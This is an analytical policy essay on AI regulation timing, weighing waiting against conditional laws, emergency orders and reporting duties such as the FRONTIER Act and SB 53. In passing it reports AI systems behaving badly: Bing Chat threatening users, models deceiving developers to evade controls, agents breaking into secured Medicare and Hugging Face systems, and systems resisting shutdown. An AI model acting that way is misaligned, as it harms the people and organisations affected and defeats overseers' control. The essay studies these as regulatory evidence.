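A legislature that decides to wait this year will face the same argument next year, because until the first catastrophe someone can always say that present models are safe but later ones may not be. If nobody has said what would count as a dangerous model, supporters of waiting can reach the same conclusion every year, even as the models and the evidence get stronger. A series of delays that each look temporary can therefore last until the catastrophe that a rule should have prevented.

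Repeating an argument doesn't make it wrong. A doctor who tells a healthy patient every year that he doesn't need surgery may be right every time, but she can also tell him which test result would change her advice. Supporters of waiting should likewise be able to say which signs of danger would change their position, because premise 3 relies on such signs, and someone who expects them must have some idea of what they will look like.

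The objection applies only to versions of the argument without a named trigger, because a legislature that accepts such a version can't know when to stop waiting. It doesn't prove that waiting was a mistake in 2024, or that AI is dangerous.

### Evidence, a judge and a date

The argument can justify waiting forever unless its supporters specify in advance what evidence would be enough for binding rules, who will judge that evidence, and when the decision to wait will be reviewed.

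The evidence that would trigger binding rules has to be specific enough that people who disagree about AI could still agree on whether it had appeared. "A model completes AISI's 32-step simulated attack without human help" is specific enough, unlike "a clearer demonstration of danger", even if some people would call that trigger too strict and others too loose.

A judge is necessary because people can disagree about whether even a precise trigger has been met. Suppose a legislature had agreed to act once a model could do tasks that take a skilled person 24 hours. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR treated cheating. Whoever chose the counting method would have decided whether the model had met the trigger.

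A review date guards against the risk that a dangerous capability appears but never triggers the rules. Testers may not look for it, their tests may be too weak to detect it, or it may take a form nobody foresaw. On the review date, the legislature would have to examine the evidence and either act or publish its reasons for waiting longer.

During the debate over SB 1047, Transformer asked people who wanted evidence-based regulation to offer "concrete triggers for action". It also warned that if lawmakers waited for a model to cross a tripwire and then took another 24 months to act, they might be too late. Most statements opposing the bill in 2024 did not include a concrete trigger.

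| Speaker | Evidence that would be enough | Judge | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | A clearer demonstration of catastrophic potential | Not named | Roughly early 2025 |
| U.S. Chamber of Commerce | Not named | Not named | Not named |
| CCIA and its coalition | Perhaps new federal standards | Not named | The following year |
| Newsom | An "empirical trajectory analysis" | By implication, the federal AI Safety Institute and his own administration | Not named |
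| Lofgren | Better tests and further study | Not named | Not named |
| LeCun | A design that can learn as well as a cat | Not named | Not named |

Ball came closest to saying when his argument should be reconsidered, because he expected the models of early 2025 to test it. The evidence from around that time was fairly favorable to his argument, since Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards only as a precaution and the laboratory trial of 2025 found no clear benefit to novices. But he set no later date, so a legislature that followed his advice would not have known when to reconsider the question.

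Karnofsky's 2024 paper on if-then commitments suggests that these requirements can be met. He also thought it too early to prescribe precautions, but a legislator could have learned roughly what to look for from his example of a tripwire, who might check for it from his plan for outside audits, and when to reopen the question from his timetable.

### How a lack of rules can cause a lack of evidence

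Naming the evidence that would end the wait helps little if nobody produces it. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that existing evidence on AI risk is biased because it depends on what companies disclose and what researchers choose to study. In February 2023, for example, Microsoft announced Bing Chat, a search assistant that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft worked on a fix but never published a report on the problem, so outside researchers could not learn which decisions had caused the behaviour.

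Researchers also learn more about harms that are easy to measure than about others, and no record of past harms can include an unprecedented one. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine times before it broke apart during its 1986 launch, and Casper and colleagues count those successful flights among the reasons engineers neglected warnings.

The other biases they describe concern the researchers, who come mostly from a few countries, tend to benefit from new technology, and often have ties to the companies that regulation would affect. In *Smokescreen*, Hiscott (2025) cites a study of a few prestigious universities in which 88% of AI faculty had at some point worked for large technology companies or received funding from them. Such ties don't make any particular finding wrong. The researchers' similar backgrounds probably matter more for research on discrimination than for research on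 catastrophic risk. For catastrophic risk, selective disclosure is the more serious problem, because developers hold most of the test results and all the records of what their internal agents do.

Companies may also avoid creating evidence. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns firms against putting possible dangers in writing, since an opposing lawyer could use the documents in court. A company with no duty to assess a risk may therefore be legally safer if nobody there writes it down. So a legislature that refuses to impose any duty until it has evidence may never get that evidence, partly because it hasn't required companies to assess the risks.

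Casper and colleagues' solution depends on distinguishing two kinds of rules. Substantive rules limit what developers can do with their systems, as a ban on an ingredient does in the food industry. Process rules limit how developers work, as a duty to print nutrition facts does. Casper and colleagues accept that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to pass process rules sooner.

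Casper and colleagues list 15 goals for such rules, including registration of models, risk assessments by outsiders, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, in February 2025 the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15 and the United States only one, a government institute for AI safety. Toner and Fist had made a similar case for reporting duties in 2023. Casper and colleagues also explain why the evidence may not appear by itself, in which case waiting for it could delay rules endlessly.

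### Tobacco, fossil fuels and demands for proof

Calls for more evidence have delayed regulation before. Casper and colleagues present three statements and invite readers to guess who made them. In 1965, a cancer doctor testifying on tobacco told Congress that it should not act without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990, the physicist Fred Singer wrote that climate science was "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". The third statement is from the 2024 letter to Newsom by Lofgren and other members of Congress.

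The resemblance is a reason to be suspicious, but it doesn't refute Lofgren, because a demand for evidence can be an excuse in one dispute and sensible in another. An important difference is that people were already dying of smoking in 1965, and the dispute was about the cause. In 2024, both sides largely agreed that AI had not yet caused a catastrophe and could not yet do so. Hiscott also notes that some leaders of AI companies draw attention to the dangers of their own products, which tobacco executives did not do.

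The tobacco case is more useful as a warning about standards of proof. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, helped organise the company's campaign of denial and later regretted it. He wrote that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". "Always" is too strong, since a demand for a specific finding by a set date would not cause endless delay. But proof that a model could cause a catastrophe is hard to define and perhaps impossible to obtain safely, so someone who demands it without naming a finding or a date can go on demanding it indefinitely.

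Some people who want policy to follow evidence still favor action. In 2024 Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*. They wanted a high standard of evidence for "highly committal" policies, which leaves room for less committal ones. They also proposed research on marginal risk, the additional risk from AI beyond that of existing technology, and a blueprint that would match possible findings to policy responses. Transformer noted that the blueprint closely resembled if-then commitments. If governments adopted one, it would specify which evidence warrants action, which most of the 2024 statements did not do.

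Casper and colleagues found these proposals easy to agree with but "unworkably vague", because nobody could tell when researchers had completed them. They also complained that five of the 17 authors had company affiliations the article did not list. The vagueness matters more, because it would be a problem whoever had written the article. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, was similarly vague in December 2024, when he wrote that policymakers should depart from existing regulation only "once we understand the marginal risks". He did not say how much evidence about those risks would be enough, and forecasts of what future models will add are always partly speculative.

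The two groups disagree less than they sound like they do. Bommasani and his co-authors also called for a registry, incident reporting and monitoring, though Casper and colleagues say they didn't specify what regulators should do to bring these about. A legislature could accept both views by requiring strong evidence for costly restrictions and requiring companies to produce that evidence.

### Smoke without a fire alarm

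People may fail to act even when evidence is plentiful. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) illustrates this with a 1968 psychology experiment in which students were answering a questionnaire when smoke began to fill the room. Students alone in the room reacted 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care reacted only 10% of the time. In five of eight groups of three real students, nobody reported the smoke, even when it made them cough.

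Yudkowsky thought the students were afraid of looking foolish. He considered smoke under a door better evidence of fire than an alarm, since most alarms are false. But people leave when an alarm rings because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody loses face by walking out. He expected no equivalent alarm before anyone built artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people across most kinds of mental work. There might be many signs that it was coming, but their meaning was "always going to be arguable".

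Yudkowsky also doubted that experts would see the technology coming. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and the brothers flew two years later. At a conference, Yudkowsky asked a panel of leading researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them offered tentative answers. He concluded that people who confidently put human-level AI decades away had no worked-out forecast to support that claim. He also argued that if astronomers saw aliens on course to land in thirty years, anyone who proposed doing nothing yet should at least have a schedule of what to do later.

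The essay is about general intelligence rather than specific dangerous capabilities, and the signs have been clearer for hacking than it might lead one to expect. But it describes fairly well what happened in 2026, when developers, the White House and Congress all saw much the same results and still disagreed about whether the time for binding rules had come.

One reader of the essay replied that people respond to fire alarms partly because they have practised since childhood, so they might also learn to respond to a somewhat arbitrary sign of danger from AI. A trigger that a legislature named in advance could be such a sign, because when a model reached it, everyone would know that everyone else had accepted it as a reason to act. But people can remove a trigger shortly before a model reaches it, as Anthropic arguably did in February 2026 when it dropped its AI R&D-4 threshold.

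If nobody set a trigger in time, people can try to reconstruct one with a *retroactive* if-then commitment, which holds them now to what they would have promised several years ago if asked. Someone in 2020 might well have said that developers should stop if their models deceived them or broke into other organisations' computers. Models have since done both, so under this commitment developers would have to stop until researchers agreed on suitable safeguards.

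Asking what commitment people would have made in 2020 is a useful check on whether their standards have slipped as they got used to more capable models. But anyone who writes that commitment today knows what has happened since, and can choose conditions that models have already met. Standards may also change for good reasons. In 2020 a high score on a virology exam might have seemed a sensible trigger for binding rules, yet models with such scores gave novices no clear advantage in the 2025 trial. A reconstructed commitment is therefore better evidence that people have been inconsistent than that models are dangerous.

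### Whether "act now" has the same flaw

Supporters of early rules can also warn every year that the next model might be dangerous, and if it turns out to be harmless, they can say the same about the one after it. They should therefore specify which findings would justify relaxing or repealing a rule, who would judge those findings, and when.

A law is somewhat more likely to be reconsidered than a decision to wait. A legislature has to vote for a law and can write an expiry date into it, and the companies that bear the burden have good reason to ask for changes. The EU relaxed parts of its AI Act within two years of the act's entry into force. Waiting can continue without a vote, and the people who would benefit from a rule against catastrophe may not know they need one. Still, many laws outlive their purpose, so the demand for a review date applies to both sides.

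Critics of precaution also point out that past alarms about technology were sometimes false. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter for the European Environment Agency, Hansen and Tickner tried to find out how often. They searched the literature, interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks, and collected 88 cases in which someone had claimed that a government regulated a nonexistent health or environmental risk. They then checked each claim against reviews by international scientific bodies or, if there were none, national reviews and journal articles.

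Four cases counted as false alarms, meaning that a government had acted and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the suspected risk was not real.

| Finding | Cases |
|---|---|
| The risk was real | About a third |
| The science was still unsettled | About a third |
| No government had regulated; the critics had looked at only part of the risk; or action against one risk had created another | Most of the rest |
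| Confirmed false alarms | 4 |

The four were a US swine flu vaccination programme, warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, US reluctance to allow food irradiation, and extra planting of maize to guard against a blight that did not return. Hansen and Tickner concluded that false alarms are rare compared with missed dangers and that fear of them is no reason to avoid warranted precaution.

The study is good evidence that critics exaggerate the number of false alarms. It can't show that only 4 in 88 precautionary rules are mistaken, because the 88 cases were not a random sample of rules. Its definition of a false alarm also keeps the count low. It is hard to prove that something is harmless, so a third of the cases remain open. The study also excluded alarms that did not lead to regulation, such as the false claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism, even though that claim discouraged parents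 from vaccinating their children. Roughly 29 cases were settled as real risks and 4 as false alarms, so about one in eight of the settled cases was a false alarm.

The swine flu case shows how a false alarm can cause harm. In 1976 a new strain infected soldiers at a base in New Jersey, and one of them died. The strain resembled the flu of 1918, and experts believed that every new strain had caused a major epidemic. President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. The epidemic never came, but about 40 million people received the vaccine and some died as a result of the programme.

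One government adviser had suggested making the vaccine but storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. Some of his colleagues thought distribution would then take too long, since in 1957 people had received only about a quarter of the doses before massive outbreaks began. Their fear was reasonable, though the adviser was right about 1976. Storing the vaccine would have reduced the harm from a false alarm, but it would have protected people only if officials could distribute it faster than the disease spread. A legislature that drafts a law and holds it back takes a similar risk of acting too slowly.

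Ball's worry that a speculative law on AI would set a precedent for other technologies is harder to test. Casper and colleagues address a related objection, that process rules are a slippery slope to stricter ones. They reply that if legislators did go further, it would be because information from the first rules had persuaded them. This is a good answer for AI, but it doesn't fully address Ball's concern, since legislators might also regulate early in other fields where nobody had collected any evidence. A law with a named trigger would set a narrower precedent, because its strict duties would begin only after a specified finding. Waiting without a trigger also sets a precedent, because companies in other fields could ask for the same treatment.

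### What companies and politicians said after the thresholds

At least two companies that called binding rules premature in 2024 stopped doing so as models became more capable. The objection that the argument can justify waiting forever therefore applies to their reasoning but not to their conduct.

In July 2024 Anthropic called catastrophic risks "still hypothetical" and opposed most enforcement before harm. By June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought that "now the risks are clearly here". In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he gave Claude Mythos Preview and its hacking ability as the main evidence. He said Anthropic had supported transparency laws first so that the evidence they produced could help legislators design stricter rules later. In a statement with the same title, Anthropic wrote that "transparency alone is no longer sufficient". It now wanted the government to be able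 to block dangerous releases, a power that SB 1047 had not given to any agency.

Anthropic's framework, published that month, also came close to meeting the three requirements (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic proposed independent evaluators, a government agency to act on their findings, and a review at least once a year of which developers the law should cover. It was less definite about how much risk would justify blocking a model.

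OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, shifted its position on state law further. In August 2025 it warned Newsom that a patchwork of state rules could slow innovation without improving safety, and asked California to align its rules with national standards (OpenAI, 2025). A year later, according to Fortune (2026), it asked California to add rules to SB 53.

On 9 September 2026, eight days after OpenAI declared that Astra had reached the Critical level, its head of global affairs called for mandatory national regulation in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). Lehane wrote that the states should "fill the vacuum" until Congress acted, and he endorsed four more California bills, two of them on independent assessors and auditors of AI. OpenAI had not previously supported some of these bills, but he said it had reconsidered "in light of the recent jump in capabilities".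 He argued that the greater risk now was "waiting too long".

Lehane also wanted companies to notify an organisation promptly in writing if their models had broken through its security and reached its protected systems or information. A legal duty to do so might have led OpenAI to tell the Australian government about the Medicare break-in sooner.

His call for "capability-based" rules left much of what would trigger them undefined. OpenAI had set out its plan in June in *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026). The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, found that the plan gave far more detail on how federal law would override state law than on thresholds, measurement methods or the bodies that would assess models. The institute concluded that most of what would make the system work "has yet to be built".

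These changes count against the claim that people who say "premature" will always say it. But neither company is a good test of that claim, because neither had argued in 2024 that it was too early for any statute. Anthropic already wanted a binding law, and OpenAI objected to regulation by a state, not to its timing. Both companies also decided for themselves when the evidence was strong enough. Anthropic had at least set a deadline in its October 2024 warning, but OpenAI cited the jump in capabilities only after it had happened, so a legislature could not have planned around it.

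Politicians moved less. When Anthropic published its framework, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) described the framework's ideas as going "far beyond anything currently under serious consideration" in Washington. Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws without setting federal standards* (2026) reported that President Trump was urging Congress to override state AI rules. Someone could want to override state rules and still want a binding federal law, but the White House chose a voluntary accord after OpenAI declared Astra Critical.

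*Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that states had passed modest bills that mirrored what the industry already did, while the most demanding bills had failed. The analysis runs only to June 2026, before the break-in at Hugging Face and the declaration about Astra, so it can't show how legislators would respond to either event.

The argument for waiting has also reappeared for stricter rules. Amodei thinks the most powerful systems may one day, perhaps soon, resemble nuclear materials more than aircraft, and that governments may then need much tougher measures. He compares these measures with the rules he now supports, which would have been hard to design in 2024, and warns against "getting ahead of ourselves". He may be right to wait, and he wants governments to prepare so that they can respond faster next time. But a comparison with nuclear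 materials is no more precise than Ball's "clearer demonstration", so legislators who accept it would again need to decide what evidence would be enough, who would judge it and when.

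## Binding rules that take effect only when a trigger is met

A legislature can answer those questions in advance by passing a conditional law, whose strict duties begin only after a specified finding. The law can also specify who makes that finding. Companies then bear little cost while models remain harmless, as supporters of waiting want, and legislators don't have to start drafting a bill if a model does turn out to be dangerous.

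*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) called for "policies that automatically trigger when AI hits certain capability milestones". The final version, with 25 authors, appeared in *Science* in May 2024. Under such policies, strict requirements would take effect automatically if AI advanced quickly and relax if progress slowed. Like an if-then commitment, such a law could appeal to people who disagree about how soon dangerous models will arrive. The paper treated companies' if-then commitments only as a temporary measure until regulation was complete. For exceptionally capable systems, it wanted governments to be ready to license development, halt it, and require security that could keep out state hackers.

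They named kinds of ability that auditors should look for, such as self-replication and breaking into computer systems, but did not say how much of any ability should count as a milestone. They also admitted that tests can sometimes demonstrate dangerous capabilities but "cannot reliably rule them out", so any decision that relies on a model being below a red line needs a large safety margin. They therefore put the burden of proof on developers, who would have to make a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that their plans keep the risk acceptable. A trigger can also put the burden of proof on developers. If strict duties apply unless a developer shows that its model is below the threshold, they apply when a test is inconclusive.

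### Disclosure and incident reports

California's SB 53 imposes duties that don't depend on any finding of danger. Frontier developers must publish their policies for managing catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents to the state. In *Radical Optionality*, an essay from the research institute LawAI, Winter and Bullock (2026) point out that the published policies resemble documents the companies were already writing voluntarily.

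SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, but only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" catastrophic risks. California's general whistleblower law protects anyone who reports a violation of law, but a developer can endanger the public without breaking the law. Winter and Bullock think a developer could probably have legally released a model with the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview without any warning.

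The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill by Jay Obernolte, would require developers to report a critical safety incident to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of knowing enough to believe one had occurred. The bill counts as incidents unauthorised access to a model's weights, loss of control of a model, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that shows increased catastrophic risk. Large developers would also have to summarise the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

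Under these rules, OpenAI might have had to report the Medicare break-in by mid-August, three days after its security team recorded it. This would have depended on officials treating the break-in as a "loss of control", a phrase the bill doesn't define. The report would have gone to the US government, not Australia's. The 72-hour deadline starts only when a developer learns of an incident, so it would not have shortened the weeks-long delay before OpenAI looked at the records it already had.

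The bill could also reduce what governments learn at first. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws as examples of the clause's targets. The override would not be delayed, but developers would have a year to publish their frameworks and the Commerce Department would have up to 180 days to set up a reporting channel. If "new" obligations include those already in force, California's duties would end months before some of the federal ones began. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, had a similar worry about a related draft, the Great American AI Act. He called it the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought it would do more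 harm than good because it would override state laws.

### Duties triggered by capability

The FRONTIER Act's heaviest routine duties are conditional, but their triggers don't depend on what a model can do. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to hire an independent verification organisation to judge whether its precautions were adequate. This duty would begin a year after the government licensed the first such organisation with room for clients, or 90 days after the developer became large enough, whichever was later.

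This avoids the EU's mistake of setting a start date without knowing when the supporting standards would be ready. But the duty would never begin if the government licensed nobody.

The bill would let officials raise its thresholds for computation, revenue and spending, but not lower them. Officials would have to take account of gains in efficiency, yet such gains are usually a reason to lower a compute threshold. Winter and Bullock give the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese company that apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base model behind its R1 reasoning model. The example dates from January 2025, months after California's legislature had settled on a $100 million threshold for SB 1047. DeepSeek's figure leaves out earlier experiments, but the gap is still very large.

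To write a true capability trigger, legislators must choose a dangerous ability and the level of it at which the rules take effect. In a follow-up for the Carnegie Endowment (2024), Karnofsky noted that most proposed tripwires had come from AI companies, which had given little explanation of how they chose them. He hoped that public analysis of threats, safeguards and costs would eventually replace the companies' judgements. A statute that adopted each company's thresholds would let the companies decide when regulation begins. Anthropic has already removed one threshold as its models approached it.

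Lori Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act may come closer to a capability trigger. Lau and colleagues cite a report that it would require developers to disclose and audit any recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build new models largely without people. But tests for that ability are among the least reliable, as METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol showed.

### Emergency orders

Emergency powers replace an automatic trigger with an official's judgement. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce act before any damage occurred, by suspending or restricting the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". This means a present or impending risk that the model would materially contribute, in a single incident, to more than $1 billion of damage or to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. The model might give someone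 help with a weapon that isn't publicly available, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control.

The Secretary could first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgement. It would take effect as soon as the developer received it and lapse after at most 45 days. The developer could demand a hearing, where the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence. To keep the restriction, the Secretary would then have to make a written finding and issue a final order, which would last 90 days and could continue only if the Secretary made a new finding. The developer could challenge a final order in a federal court in Washington, D.C., but the order would stay in force unless the court suspended it. Breaking an order could cost $10 million per violation per day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years.

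Forty-five days may be too short to gather evidence about a model's biological risks. The laboratory work alone in the 2025 trial of novices took eight weeks, so a Secretary worried that a model could help people work with viruses would have to rely on faster and weaker tests. The order would at least cover internal use, where the break-ins of 2026 began. It would do little about published weights, because it would bind the developer and people who knowingly acted with the developer, but not everyone who had a copy.

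These orders would also be the only way any federal official, including the President, could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would prevent the government from seizing a laboratory under the Defense Production Act for that reason, an option Ball's case for waiting partly relied on.

Governments can abuse emergency powers, which is why Winter and Bullock left wider emergency authority out of their proposals. They cite a contract dispute in which, in their view, the Department of War punished Anthropic by misusing powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies. But they acknowledge that in a real emergency a government might need the steps the department took or threatened, such as forcing a company to modify a model.

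Anthropic's draft bill would require a judge's approval to halt a model. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises the draft, which Anthropic has shared with members of Congress but not published. The draft has the same limits of $1 billion and 50 people killed or seriously injured, and covers only biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that escape their developer's control. Outside evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk of this kind to the Commerce Department. Only that department could act, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to halt the model.

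A judge could stop an official from using a safety law for political retaliation. But the model could presumably keep running until the judge ruled. The House bill would let the Secretary halt it first and argue the case afterwards. Anthropic has an interest in the stricter procedure, both as a developer and as the company in the dispute with the Department of War.

The draft bill's trigger also seems narrower than the one Anthropic proposed in June. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reported that the June proposal would let governments block models posing a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", and Quartz (2026) counted four categories of such risk. The draft bill names three and requires the danger to be near.

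Senate negotiators were discussing a different arrangement in September, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Developers would have a duty to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and the government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe. A company that disagreed would have to go to court. The negotiators had published no text and had not settled how much power the government would have.

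### Pausing first and permitting later

All these proposals let development continue until somebody finds a reason to stop it. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, instead starts with a restriction and uses the trigger to end it. According to Crowell & Moring, the act would ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency existed to protect the public.

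The main advantage of such a law is that it doesn't depend on anyone detecting a danger in time. But it restricts developers immediately, even if the next models are harmless, and Congress could prolong the pause by failing to set up the agency. A pause in the United States also wouldn't bind developers elsewhere. Winter and Bullock doubt that restricting AI in democracies would make a catastrophe less likely overall, since research would almost certainly continue in authoritarian states.

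The bill's criteria for superintelligence include the ability to speed up AI research, to break into secured systems, and to keep operating when a person tries to shut the system down. OpenAI's agents have already broken into secured systems. If a system needs to meet only some of the criteria, the ban might cover models that few people would call superintelligent.

Representative Ted Lieu plans to introduce the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to be able to shut their systems down and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown when a system caused certain catastrophic incidents. This trigger is easier to recognise than a risk, but it comes too late to prevent the first catastrophe.

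| Proposal | Who could stop a model | On what evidence | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, provisional order | Secretary of Commerce | A preliminary judgement of imminent catastrophic risk | At once, for up to 45 days |
| FRONTIER Act, final order | Secretary of Commerce | A written finding of the same risk | At once, for 90 days at a time |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks | A foreseeable, near-term risk above the limits | When the judge rules |
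| Senate negotiations | The government | A judgement that the model is unsafe | Not settled |
| Lieu's planned bill | Secretary of Homeland Security | A catastrophic incident | After the harm |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | Congress, by passing it | None beyond the statute | At once, until an agency exists |

### Building capacity without heavy duties

Winter and Bullock's strategy, radical optionality, is to avoid heavy regulation for now while building the government's capacity to regulate competently if it has to. They expect this to take years, because officials have to recruit scarce experts, set up secure testing and learn to handle sensitive reports. If the government started only once the danger was unmistakable, it would probably be too late to respond proportionately.

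They would require reports to a federal agency, protect whistleblowers, fund government testers, write security standards for model weights and recruit a reserve of private experts for emergencies. The strategy is "radical" because of how much they would spend. They argue that governments should accept almost any cost to taxpayers, even if a measure has a 95% chance of being wasted, but should be wary of hindering innovation. The measures they favour would place little burden on companies. They estimate that a reporting rule the Commerce Department proposed during the Biden administration would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months.

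They consider the objection that officials with new powers will look for excuses to use them. They reply that elected politicians should supervise the agencies, and that reports, tests and better hiring are harder to abuse than a power to halt development. This is convincing for most of the measures they propose. The plan is weaker on when regulation should follow, because they want it "when and if it becomes clear" that it is needed, without saying what would make it clear. A government that followed their advice would be better at recognising danger and writing rules, but might still have to wait for Congress to vote.

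They suggest conditional rules as one way to keep regulation flexible, so their plan is compatible with a conditional law. Testers and trained officials would provide the evidence, and the law would specify what happens when they find a dangerous capability.

### The expected cost of a conditional law

The earlier calculation can be extended to a conditional law. Suppose that maintaining one costs 0.5, mostly for people to watch for the trigger. If they detect a danger in time, the duties begin without a new vote, cost 5 and prevent 60% of the loss. That is better than the 40% for a rule written entirely in advance, because an agency can work out details once the danger is known. It is worse than the 80% for a later statute, because legislators had to guess at the outline. The expected cost is

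0.5 + p[d(c + 0.4L) + (1 − d)L]

where p is the chance of danger, d the chance of detecting it in time, c the cost of the duties and L the loss. The table keeps the other invented values, including a 60% chance that lawmakers who wait will respond in time.

| Chance of detection, d | Act now | Wait | Conditional law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 65 | 57.1 | 47.0 |
| 0.7 | 65 | 66.6 | 58.9 |
| 0.6 | 65 | 71.4 | 64.8 |
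| 0.5 | 65 | 76.2 | 70.8 |

A conditional law removes legislative delay, but it still depends on someone detecting the danger. If the chance of detection is 0.7, the conditional law costs less than either waiting or acting now. At 0.5, it still costs less than waiting but more than acting now. The conditional law and acting now cost the same at about 0.6. Below that, acting now is better even though it prevents less of the loss, because an early rule works whether or not anyone notices the danger.

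If the chance of detection is 70%, waiting does better than the conditional law once legislators have more than about a 74% chance of acting in time, because they would then usually pass the better rule. Congress's record so far doesn't support a figure that high.

Reporting duties make a conditional law more valuable. In the earlier example, they cost 1 and raised the chance of detection from 0.7 to 0.9. With a conditional law also in place, the total expected cost is about 48, compared with about 58 when legislators have the reports but still need to pass a statute.

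A conditional law therefore suits cyberattacks, where tests have given some warning, better than theft of model weights, where security duties should apply from the start. For biological weapons, it would probably work only if developers bore the burden of proof.

### Triggers set too high

A high trigger protects companies from false alarms, but it can keep a law from taking effect until the harm has started. The events of 2026 provide a rough test of this for cyberattacks.

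| Possible trigger | When it would have been met | Compared with the Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|---|
| A developer treats a model as High for cyberattack | February 2026 | Five months before |
| A model completes AISI's 32-step simulated attack | April 2026 | Three months before |
| A developer cannot rule out the Critical level | 7 August 2026 | Nearly four weeks after |
| A developer declares the Critical level | 1 September 2026 | Seven weeks after |
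| A model causes more than $1 billion of damage, or kills or seriously injures more than 50 people | Not by November 2026 | Not met |

A statute tied to OpenAI's highest threshold would have taken effect too late for the break-in. An earlier trigger would have prevented it only if the resulting duties had covered internal testing, and the right trigger is easy to pick in hindsight. Baker Botts notes that none of the incidents the leading laboratories had disclosed had caused more than $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. The House bill and Anthropic's draft refer to the risk of such harm, so they could apply before it happens, but an official who wanted to avoid a fight could cite the lack of comparable damage as a reason not to act.

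How high the trigger should be depends on the duties it imposes. Suppose that a high trigger catches half of dangerous models and no harmless ones, while a low trigger catches 85% of dangerous models but also half of harmless ones. If the duties cost 5, the expected cost is about 52 with the low trigger and 71 with the high one. If the duties cost 50, perhaps because they halt development, the expected cost is about 76 with the low trigger and 73 with the high one. Legislators should therefore set a low trigger for cheap precautions and a higher one for a halt.

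The FRONTIER Act sets a low trigger for reports and a very high one for orders, and provides for less in between. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, notes that three of the four kinds of reportable incident require no harm, but complains that the government could "still only act on large events". Verification organisations could recommend corrections before a risk became imminent. The bill doesn't itself require developers to adopt these corrections, but it leaves room for regulations that would.

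### Disputed findings and repeal

Mythos Preview finished AISI's simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts, so a statute that took effect when a model "completed" the attack would have to specify whether one success was enough. It would also have to specify which version of the model to test, how much computing power to allow, and whether the developer could contest the result before the duties began. A company facing an expensive duty would have good reason to dispute each of these points.

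Legislators could leave such details to an agency, but Winter and Bullock note that the Supreme Court has recently limited how much rulemaking power Congress can delegate. If Congress writes the test into the statute instead, the test will become outdated, as SB 1047's dollar threshold would have.

Emergency powers add another uncertainty, because the official who holds them may decline to use them. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary "may" issue an order but doesn't have to, even when a verification organisation reports an imminent catastrophic risk. A Secretary in an administration opposed to AI regulation might want more evidence than the bill requires.

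A later government can also repeal a conditional law before it applies. The law may have few defenders at that point, because no company has yet organised its work around the duties and the public has seen no benefit. For example, the government eventually abandoned the Commerce Department's proposed reporting rule after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that repeal, a court or a reluctant official stops the law from working after somebody detects the danger, and that nothing replaces it. With a 0.7 probability of detection, the law's expected cost rises from 58.9 to about 67, slightly more than the expected cost of waiting. But an early rule could also be repealed. If it had the same 20% chance of failing, its expected cost would rise from 65 to about 72.

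A statute is harder to remove than an executive order or a company's promise because Congress must pass another law to repeal it, and Congress passes few laws. By Winter and Bullock's count, only 27 bills became law in 2023. A rule is less secure if the statute lets officials change the trigger themselves. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials could raise the compute threshold above the size of existing models with 180 days' notice and no vote in Congress.
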